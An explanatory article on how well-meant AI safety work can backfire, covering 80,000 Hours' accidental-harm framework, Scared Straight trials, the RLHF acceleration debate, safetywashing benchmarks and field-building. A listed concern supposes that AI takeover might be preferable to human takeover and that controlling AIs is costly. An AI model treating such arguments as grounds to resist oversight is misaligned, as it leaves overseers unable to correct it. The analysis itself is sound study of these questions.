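# Accidental harm: when well-meant AI safety work makes things worse

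## What counts as accidental harm

Accidental harm is harm that people cause while trying to do good. The term is used in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where their money and careers will help most. Many of them have concluded that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and have tried to prevent one by doing technical research, recruiting and funding researchers, campaigning, or advising governments. Some of that work may have increased the danger.

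The article *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* set out the idea. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel wrote it in October 2018 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and the organisation has revised it since.

### The comparison with what would have happened

80,000 Hours is concerned with people "leaving the world worse than it would have been" if they had not acted. This compares the outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action, rather than with how things stood beforehand. People's intuitions tend to be wrong on this point.

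The article's example is a first-year medical student who comes across a badly injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid and takes charge. A passer-by was about to call an ambulance and now doesn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, the pedestrian might have a 50% chance of surviving with no help, 60% with the student's first aid, and 90% with an ambulance and an experienced doctor. The student then raises the chance of survival by ten points compared with no help, but leaves it thirty points lower than if the passer-by had made the call. The student may do everything competently and the patient may visibly improve, so nobody at the scene has any reason to notice the loss. 80,000 Hours concedes, however, that the ambulance is now free to go to someone else, perhaps someone in a worse state.

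The EA Forum's *Accidental harm* entry defines the term differently, as harm "resulting from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good". The two definitions differ on cases where someone sees that a project may backfire but goes ahead on a bad estimate of the odds. 80,000 Hours counts the resulting harm as accidental, though most of its article is about people who were trying to be careful.

Estimating a counterfactual is hard even for people who do it professionally. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes how Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, followed up some of the career changes for which the organisation had taken credit in 2018. When Cotra asked in more detail what people would have done without 80,000 Hours, some gave it a much smaller role. Cotra estimated that the organisation had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor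 of two.

80,000 Hours doesn't count bad luck as accidental harm, where somebody made the best decision available and it turned out badly. It also excludes solving a problem that was better left unsolved. The first exclusion is sensible for anyone who has to judge a decision, but it means that a bad result isn't enough to establish accidental harm. One also has to ask what a competent person could have known at the time. The second exclusion is harder to maintain in a discussion of AI, as Schmied's list below shows.

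### A programme that backfired

Medicine calls harm caused by treatment "iatrogenic", and often defines it more narrowly. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* defines harm as a sustained deterioration that the treatment directly caused. That would exclude the injured pedestrian, who got better, but less than they should have. The same paper explains why single cases reveal so little about cause. If a depressed patient gets worse during therapy, the cause may be the therapy, the illness or something else in the patient's life, and probably nobody can tell which. A randomised trial can show the therapy's effect by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones.

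*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) applies the medical comparison to AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. It describes a loop in which visible safety failures create demand for stronger alignment, which narrows the ethical reasoning open to the model. The evidence is a behavioural index of the model's outputs, so it concerns side effects within the model rather than whether the world ends up worse.

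Scared Straight is the usual example of accidental harm that researchers have measured. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began giving aggressive talks to teenagers who were in trouble or seemed likely to be, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months, but it gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not attended. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme.

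*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine trials of such prison visits. The trials ran in eight US states between 1967 and 1992 and covered 946 young people, almost all male. Each trial assigned people, at random or by alternation, to either a programme or a control group that got none.

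Seven trials had usable official records of later offending. The same team's Cochrane review, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, pools them into an odds ratio of 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of a group would have offended without the programme, that ratio means about 42% offended with it. One of the worst results came from New Jersey itself, where 41% of participants committed new offences against 11% of the controls, but three of the eleven agencies in that trial had assigned their cases incorrectly. Without that trial, the pooled ratio falls to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11), which still indicates harm, though the lower bound is close to no effect.

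In the Illinois trial, 17% of participants had further contact with the police, against 12% of controls, a difference that could be chance. The participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys unanimously supported the programme. In the California trial, participants did better on all eight measures of attitude, but 81% of them were arrested within a year, against 67% of controls. An organiser would see the enthusiasm and improved attitudes, but would need court and police records and a control group to tell whether the programme affected arrests.

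80,000 Hours classes this as a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. That is partly fair, because there was already evidence of harm. Petrosino and colleagues report that in 1967 Michigan's Department of Corrections randomly assigned 60 boys to a reformatory tour or no tour, and found that 43% of those who went reoffended, against 17% of the rest. But the result appeared only in an unpublished internal report, which gave it little emphasis, and the New Jersey inmates, who started eight years later, could hardly have known about it.

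Later work has softened the finding somewhat. *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) pooled 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant overall effect in either direction. However, it also included programmes in which former prisoners visit schools, non-randomised studies, and outcomes such as attitudes, which improved. The result is a reason to doubt that every programme of this type does harm, but only a weak reason to doubt that the original prison visits increased offending.

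Whether a programme appears harmful can also depend on when its effects are measured. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair got a counsellor. Counsellors visited the 253 chosen boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. Assessments in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Thirty years after the programme, the counselled men were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism and to have died before 35. After 72 years, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference in mortality (relative risk 1.05, interval 0.99 to 1.11). It examined only deaths, so it doesn't change the earlier findings on crime and drinking.

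Nobody can run a randomized trial of AI safety, because there is only one history and no control group. People have to reason instead from how similar projects tend to go wrong.

### Six routes to harm

80,000 Hours describes six, running from the most obvious to the least.

The first kind of accidental harm comes from mistakes of judgement. For example, someone new to a field might learn that a technology could be used as a weapon and warn the public, which alerts people who would like to use it. Such mistakes are more likely when people act alone, because if any one person can go ahead, the decision falls to the most optimistic (the unilateralist's curse). The organisation admits in *Our mistakes* that in a call before 2019, one of its advisers was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person advised later published work that they came to regret because it might help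 make dangerous technologies possible.

Another kind of accidental harm is reputational damage, which spreads from one project to everyone associated with it. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was well known for "earning to give" (taking highly paid work in order to donate the money), and 80,000 Hours had held him up as a positive example. Smaller failures count as well. A founder who pitches a half-formed idea to every sympathetic millionaire may make those donors less willing to meet the next applicant, and a young field that publishes a lot of mediocre papers may put off the best graduate students.

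Diverting resources is a less visible harm. A project can do good and still be a net loss if its staff and donations would otherwise have gone somewhere better. In a 2018 talk at the conference EA Global, Max Dalton argued that one of the bigger harms done by Intentional Insights, an outreach group, was the time that senior staff elsewhere spent working out how to persuade it to stop. Dalton also pointed out that donors and recruits provide a safeguard by judging a project for themselves before they join it. This works less well when the person asking is unusually persuasive.

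Of the routes to accidental harm, locked-in choices are the one where 80,000 Hours has the most mistakes of its own to admit. In its early days it promoted earning to give, especially through jobs in finance. It thought this was a good option but wasn't confident it was the best, and the idea easily attracted publicity. Both 80,000 Hours and effective altruism became identified with the advice, and many people still think it is the organisation's top recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary. Dalton thought that by 2018 people were reducing the correction to "No one should earn to give", which was equally wrong. When 80,000 Hours found in 2020 that engaged readers overestimated how strongly it favoured AI careers over its other priorities, it chose milder corrections than a blunt denial because it feared another overreaction.

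The medical student crowded out the passer-by, and announcing a project can do the same to other people. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would research careers, it delayed anyone else in the movement from starting a similar project. If the people who announce a project never do it, no benefit offsets the loss. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who decided not to found a local group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive.

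The last kind of accidental harm is other coordination problems. When someone joins a small field such as AI policy, the people already there have to spend time keeping everyone's plans consistent. Trust is also harder to maintain in a large group whose members keep changing.

Mistakes and scandals happen when something goes wrong. But a project can also divert money, lock in a bad strategy or keep a better team out while meeting all its targets. Those harms are much harder to catch in an ordinary evaluation.

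### Fragile fields

The same mistake does more damage in some fields than in others. In its October 2018 announcement, *New article*, 80,000 Hours called fields such as reducing extinction risk "fragile". The first people to work on a neglected problem have an outsized influence on its reputation, who else joins and early decisions that are hard to undo.

80,000 Hours expects accidental harm to be more likely where a field has no settled reputation or direction, where feedback is too poor to show whether anyone is succeeding, and where experts disagree, so that outsiders judge the problem by the people working on it. The risk is greater still when opponents could exploit a mistake or the work involves sensitive information. Less obviously, it also rises when things are already going unusually well, because a random shock is then more likely to hurt than to help. Global health carries less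 of this risk because it is an enormous field, widely accepted as legitimate, and often able to measure its results.

The article suggests that AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends. People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, its reputation is unsettled, and success is hard to measure. A central aim is also to coordinate groups with conflicting interests, and a clumsy intervention there can do damage even if the policy behind it is sound. This argument is based on the structure of the field rather than a count of cases, and part of it is out of date. Since 2018, more and larger forces have become involved in AI, and the safety community has lost relative power. One beginner's error should therefore matter less overall than it did then, although the field's growth does not remove the lack of feedback.

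80,000 Hours worried that cautious people, who least need its article's warning about accidental harm, would be the most likely to take it to heart. If they withdraw and careless people carry on, the average project gets worse, and the warning has itself done accidental harm. There is no obvious fix, but the organisation stresses that the risks are much smaller in some fields than in others, and that it is also bad when qualified people see a gap and wait for somebody better to fill it.

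### Routes specific to AI

The six routes would apply to almost any cause. For AI in particular there is a list from June 2026, by Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a post on the EA Forum. Its entries, shortened:

- Bad regulation can make things worse, and governance work can raise the risk of great-power conflict, political polarisation, authoritarianism or misuse.
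- Activists can turn people against the cause.
- A takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and much safety work makes the human kind relatively more likely.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile or less "mentally healthy".
- Future AIs may have interests that matter morally, which lowers the value of preventing human extinction and raises the possible cost of controlling AIs.
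- Misleading or weak work can lend itself to safetywashing (passing off ordinary capability gains as progress in safety) or create a false sense of security.
- Growth and professionalisation can erode integrity and honest thinking.
- Safety work can speed up AI progress, a worry that people have raised about RLHF (training models towards answers that people rate highly) and about safety-minded people's part in founding AI companies.

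The entries about human takeover and the moral status of AIs concern whether a project's success would be good, a question that 80,000 Hours set aside, rather than how a project could go wrong. Somebody who takes these concerns seriously cannot resolve them by checking that a project is competent and well coordinated.

Schmied left out several candidates as implausible or minor, including the idea that stories of AI doom in the training data will shape how models behave, and the loss of credibility if predictions of doom fail. Readers disagreed about how much weight each danger deserved. In a reply, Geoffrey Miller thought safetywashing by AI companies was the most significant. Jamie Harris raised the possibility that the risks from AI will prove small or easy to overcome, in which case safety work will have delayed its benefits and drawn talent away from better uses.

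Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", but holds the figure loosely enough that modest new evidence could change it. The post opens with a similar admission from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, who works on AI safety and is excited about it, yet thinks the odds of doing good rather than harm are "worse than 51/49". These are personal judgements, and neither man derives his number from anything. The probability that the work is net positive also doesn't measure how large the good and bad outcomes are. With a 60% chance of one unit of good and a 40% chance of two units of harm, the expected result is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, a loss. Nor can a total for the whole field show which parts did harm, since research, recruiting and campaigning may have had different effects.

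## Judging safety research

A method that makes an AI system do what people want also tends to make it more useful, and useful systems attract money and researchers. A gain in AI capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work is called a capabilities externality. Such a gain leaves people less time to prepare for dangerous AI.

### The break-even sum

Judging a project therefore means setting the risk it removes against the time it costs. Let R be the reduction in risk, t the time by which the work brings dangerous AI forward, and h the risk that each lost unit of time adds. Then:

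net benefit = R − (t × h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, but each week by which it brings dangerous AI forward raises that chance by 0.02 points. If it brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks, the project still lowers the chance by 0.06 points overall. At five weeks the two effects cancel out, and at eight weeks the project raises the chance by 0.06 points.

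Even someone sure of how much risk a project removes (R) and how much risk each lost week adds (h) needs to know, to within a few weeks, how much the project speeds up AI development (t). That is difficult because only acceleration that nobody else would have supplied counts. R and h are no easier to estimate. If each lost week adds only 0.005 points of risk, a project that removes 0.1 points breaks even at twenty weeks.

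Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's early work on RLHF, has asked critics of safety research for this kind of estimate, and he attempted one for the whole field in an online comment. He guessed that safety researchers are 1–10% of all AI researchers, and that they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. He counted a month of faster capabilities as ten times as bad as a month of faster safety research is good. Multiplying these gives a harm of 1–10% of the benefit, and further corrections brought his estimate down to about 1%.

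Christiano thinks people disagree mainly about the second guess. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as full-time capabilities researchers do, the harm rises to 10–100% of the benefit. Some people also think one project, RLHF, sped up AI far more than a field-wide average suggests.

### The RLHF dispute

In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict these judgments. They then adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers score highly. RLHF helped turn models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into assistants that follow instructions.

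Christiano and others at OpenAI began applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to simple tasks in 2017, and by 2019 a team started by Geoffrey Irving had applied it to language models. Christiano saw it as a step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF, in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano defended the work on three main grounds in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

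He argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, since it was becoming more valuable commercially, and that cruder methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He also thought researchers need basic methods before they can study harder problems. Few people will work on the ways RLHF might fail if nobody has built it, and more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

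Christiano's remaining argument concerned "overhang", the progress that delay stores up for later. He argued that if developers avoid RLHF, people underestimate what models can do, then catch up abruptly when they find out. He preferred a world in which training a transformative system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because low spending can increase suddenly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought RLHF had made the product commercially viable and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He noted that people working on RLHF had earlier justified the work by saying it might not happen without them. If so, they could hardly excuse its side effects by saying it was bound to happen.

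Christiano's answer was that RLHF was always going to happen, and that doing it early let researchers start sooner on the follow-up work. This is consistent, since both the benefit and the harm then come from RLHF arriving earlier. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected it to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it needed. Researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF, so the early start helped less than he had hoped.

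The two men came closer once they used numbers. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra AI investment, out of a total of $200–500 billion in 2023. Christiano had called the $10 billion unreasonable, but was happy to accept it as an increase of 2–5% on so broad a total. (Another commenter thought the total far too high, and put the major companies' spending nearer $50 billion.)

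Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, and saw some chance that the release had made a huge difference to the race. Christiano later guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

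On the invented numbers above, a project breaks even at five weeks, so ChatGPT would be a gain under Christiano's range and a loss under Habryka's. However, RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, which would be at least 4–8 weeks. Neither man estimated how much risk RLHF had removed. Christiano said that losing a week did little harm in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the danger, but he didn't quantify the harm. Without these estimates, they could not have said whether the work was worth it, even if they had agreed on the number of weeks.

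### How the argument has aged

Some later evidence supports Habryka's view that RLHF was commercially important. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved erratically and had apparently not been trained with RLHF. Habryka treated Sydney as a test of the best alternative to RLHF. Others in the same discussion blamed poor training, since some earlier models without RLHF had not repeated themselves as Sydney did.

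Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred the answers of a small RLHF model to those of a model over 100 times larger. By his reading, the larger model had been trained on good examples but without RLHF. The smaller one had been trained to please raters, so the test probably made it look better than it was. Ngo also quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who had doubted that the method would work but concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

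Ngo's better point is that the "other people" also had safety motives. Researchers with such motives pioneered RLHF for chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and each group could say that another would do it anyway. That weakens the defence without refuting it, because researchers with no interest in safety might have developed it a little later.

The overhang argument has held up worst. Ngo objects that people defended speeding up whichever input they happened to work on, and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow progress later. They usually expected that bottleneck to be hardware. But many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software without more hardware. In that case, using up the overhang early mostly made the danger arrive sooner.

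Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced models, replied to Ngo and defended most of Christiano's case. He argued that if debate seemed to work, researchers would need to compare it with a simpler method like RLHF to know whether the debating itself had helped. He did, however, call the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

Ngo objects that people could too easily adapt the reasoning to justify what they already wanted to do, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. In a companion post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he lists building automated alignment researchers as a likely repeat of the mistake.

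Some researchers have kept quiet instead. Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several promising ways to improve language models and wrote none of them up. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble with funding and keeping staff. Ngo cites a researcher known as Janus, who noticed that models do better when they reason step by step but did not publicise this widely. Silence can delay the spread of an idea only until somebody else has it, and this technique became mainstream a little over a year later.

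### False reassurance

Safety work can also do harm without adding to capabilities, if it leads developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. This is a form of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. For example, if a safeguard halves the chance of an accident in each deployment and the developer responds with three times as many deployments, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

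Progress on alignment appears to be reassuring people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both men may be right. Reassurance does harm only if it is false or leads people to take risks that outweigh the improvement. One reason to worry is that, according to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), alignment has not improved enough to keep up with the higher stakes, even though more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures.

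Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, distinguishes legible from illegible safety problems, which helps identify the work most likely to cause accidental harm. Company leaders and governments can recognise legible problems, such as a chatbot that insults customers, but find illegible ones hard to notice or understand. Companies have their own reasons to fix legible problems and may hold a product back until they do. Solving those problems for them can therefore bring deployment forward while the illegible ones remain.

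In the discussion of Ngo's post, the LessWrong commenter Raemon applied this argument to commercially useful safety work. Raemon argued that without safety researchers' help, companies would have reached the same problems later, leaving as much time afterwards to learn from them and more time beforehand to work on the obscure ones. By default, Raemon considers such work "probably worse than useless" unless someone gives a specific reason to think otherwise.

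A commenter in the same thread objected that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to want to fix it, but not nearly obvious enough for the world to wait for a fix. Companies may then deploy with the problem half-solved, which would make early work on it valuable. So it matters whether the developer would have waited. A safety team can look for evidence by checking which problems delayed past releases and which ones the company shipped with.

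### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a general argument against safety measures. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

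1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at that point.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

This argument implies that we should not provide safety measures. It isn't meant to cover every safeguard, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

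"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" considers three replies to the argument that safety work can make things worse by letting AI become more powerful before it fails. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but expect to limit the damage. Holists say we should look beyond the first failure, because people may learn from it, AI's benefits may outweigh it, or the worst will happen anyway and we can still prevent smaller disasters before then.

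Cappelen and colleagues answer all three with much the same points. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, a temporary lapse does more harm when the system is more powerful. They concede that a measure that both prevents falls and softens them, like handles fixed to the rock, could be a great idea, and that they have no knock-down answer to someone who hopes that a bad enough first failure would end the climbing for good.

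A natural objection is to reject the premise that failure is certain, but this works only if safety measures make failure much less likely. Suppose failure is certain without the measures and does 10 units of harm, while a failure with them would do 30. The measures are worth having only if they cut the chance of failure below one in three. If the later failure would do 1,000 units of harm, they have to cut it below one in a hundred. But if harm has a ceiling and AI can already do close to that much, a later failure is hardly worse than an early one, and delaying it is a gain.

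The analogy also assumes that a low fall ends the climb. But an AI company might patch the system after a small disaster and carry on. Withholding safety measures would then lead to the small disaster and later the large one. The paper's reply is that if the reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for each. That doesn't show that early failures would slow anyone down, which is the reason for wanting them.

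The premise of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails, is true of only some measures. On LessWrong, a reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting AI development, the main measure that prominent advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky are calling for. A pause would aim to keep AI from becoming more powerful. The paper's argument is therefore best used against work that makes the next, more powerful system easier to deploy. Researchers doing such work should have to say how much it will reduce the chance of failure.

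### Measuring safetywashing

A safety benchmark that mostly measures capability makes safetywashing easy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to identify such benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

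A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 81.5% between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. It treats anything below 40% as low. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models do worse on the benchmark.

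| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
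| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, and it was hard to tell in advance which would. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is an example. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a developer could report better "calibration" just by training a larger model.

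A high correlation suggests that a safety property will probably improve as models get more capable, so extra work on it may achieve little that would not have happened anyway. It does not show that the property is unimportant, or that research on it speeds up AI. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

The method also cannot detect whether a project brings deployment forward, which was Habryka's worry. Resistance to jailbreaks passes the test easily, because more capable models in the sample were, if anything, worse at it. But a company that is afraid of what users will get its chatbot to say may launch it only once it has that resistance, so work on jailbreaks could lead to an earlier launch. The correlation doesn't measure t or h in the break-even sum.

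For a single piece of research, applying the technique to one model and measuring the effect on both its safety and its capabilities is more informative. This fits a standard that Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the paper, have proposed: research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities and leave systems safer than the usual course of development would have made them. Work that merely raises both together would not qualify. However, Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often stopped holding the model constant once a benchmark became popular, because improving the model was an easier way to raise the score.

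## Judging field-building and safety-minded companies

People who learn enough to make AI safer also learn much of what AI companies need to make it more powerful. Field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI risk, can therefore backfire even when the teaching is sound. Judging a programme requires knowing where its trainees end up, on which there is some data, and what they would have done otherwise, on which there is very little.

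### Where the trainees go

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. MATS reported that 49% of the respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

That 1.4% represents one person. MATS had first reported 7%, or five people, but two of them had finished the programme too late to count and another two had answered late. Including those two late answers would make the figure 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS considers this misleading because other late replies would still be left out. The larger problem is that about 85 alumni didn't reply. If ten of them had gone into capabilities, the true share would be about 7%. A survey in 2025 received 123 replies, but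 *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to answer.

Someone at MATS has since given a less flattering figure from longer-term career data: eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. Whether that is good enough depends on how many new capabilities researchers one new safety researcher offsets. Call that number k. If a programme produces S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers, then, counting in units of the good that one safety researcher does:

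net benefit = S − C/k

The same person guessed that k is probably closer to 100, but thought 10 was also reasonable. For eight safety researchers and one capabilities researcher, the result is 8 − 1/100 = 7.99 if k is 100 and 8 − 1/10 = 7.9 if k is 10. The programme would do net harm only if a capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher did good.

The guesses are so high because few people work on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. Capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the ratio between them improves from 10:1 to 7:1. If only the ratio matters, k is the existing ratio, 10. But the extra capabilities researchers still bring dangerous AI closer, so safety researchers could run out of time despite the better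 ratio.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum assumes that a safety job does good on balance. Remmelt Ellen disputes this for the leading AI companies in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). Ellen argues that alignment techniques help companies sell products and that research into dangerous capabilities gives colleagues ideas for building them. Ellen also argues that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians. If these effects outweigh the good a typical safety researcher does, no positive k exists, and a programme would do harm even if it sent every graduate into a safety job.

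80,000 Hours, whose job board lists such positions, replied that working at these companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. Another commenter argued that the companies would otherwise fill the jobs with people who were less skilled and less worried. If so, taking such a job does less good as well as less harm, as in the RLHF dispute. The remaining effect is mostly the influence of a worried employee instead of an unworried one, which nobody has measured.

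The sum also counts careers as if the programme had created them. MATS aims mainly to get people into safety work sooner, so for many alumni the benefit is some extra months or years of research rather than a whole career. Some of the alumni who work on capabilities would also have done so anyway. One alumnus said in the 2024 survey that without MATS they would probably not have gone into technical research at all, and that they were less than 70% sure this was a good thing.

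Other programmes publish less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* compared several and found that only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or give the number of graduates.

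### The case for recruiting more people

Asya Bergal helps fund these programmes at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she argues that too few people want to run them. She reasons that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to AI risk, you almost double your lifetime impact. She thinks many recent hires at research and policy organisations would do more good by founding a field-building group or joining one early.

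The multiplier depends on being able to change people's careers, and Bergal's evidence for that is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Her team asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without offering a list. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation her team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global conferences (12%).

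Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and the respondents knew that the survey came from a funder of those organisations. Most of the influences they reported date from 2020 to 2022. The survey was also unlikely to include people whom a university group had put off AI safety, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that. Ajeya Cotra's follow-up for 80,000 Hours showed that naming an influence doesn't prove it made the difference. The survey is decent evidence that these programmes change careers, but poor evidence about whether the changes were good.

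Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or empowering individuals who make things worse (she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried). Her best guess is still that the work has been very positive overall, but this is a general judgement without numbers.

Oliver Habryka, the critic of RLHF, thinks that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he is suspicious of programmes that mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and hopeful about those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By this test, an alumnus on an AI company's safety team may well be a bad outcome, but the MATS survey would usually have counted that person as a success, since alumni on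 such teams generally chose the alignment category. A breakdown of alumni by employer would help more here than a better estimate of k.

### Companies that began as safety projects

People worried about AI risk also helped create the companies now competing to build AI. A post from around 2022 on the blog Astral Codex Ten described the connection. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was an early proponent of AI safety and wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets close. OpenAI's founding statement warned of the damage that human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI a grant in 2017. Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who left OpenAI, and most of $580 million in early funding came from effective altruists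 and the related rationalist community.

These links vary in strength. The donors who gave Anthropic most of its early money clearly helped create it. But Legg's and Hassabis's worries don't show that the safety movement caused DeepMind, since the two were ambitious scientists who might have founded it anyway. Critics also say that people in the movement introduced DeepMind's founders to each other and encouraged the founding of OpenAI, though one commenter who raised this admitted they hadn't looked into the history.

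Each new company also undermined the reasoning behind the previous one. Astral Codex Ten speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders, so that nobody would have to race. OpenAI then began competing with DeepMind, and Anthropic later competed with both.

In an online discussion, one commenter argued that if these foundings count as field-building, then field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. He said the same movement had built a long public record of altruistic concern about AI and become one of the few groups people turn to when they want to know what to do about it. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, but also found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative.

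Habryka's rule is fair as accounting, but it makes the wrong comparison for most decisions, because nobody had to choose between the whole movement and nothing. A donor who backed Anthropic could have paid for research and public warnings instead. The movement's wider benefits count in the company's favour only to the extent that they depended on it. Some did, since AI companies have paid for safety teams and given them access to the latest models.

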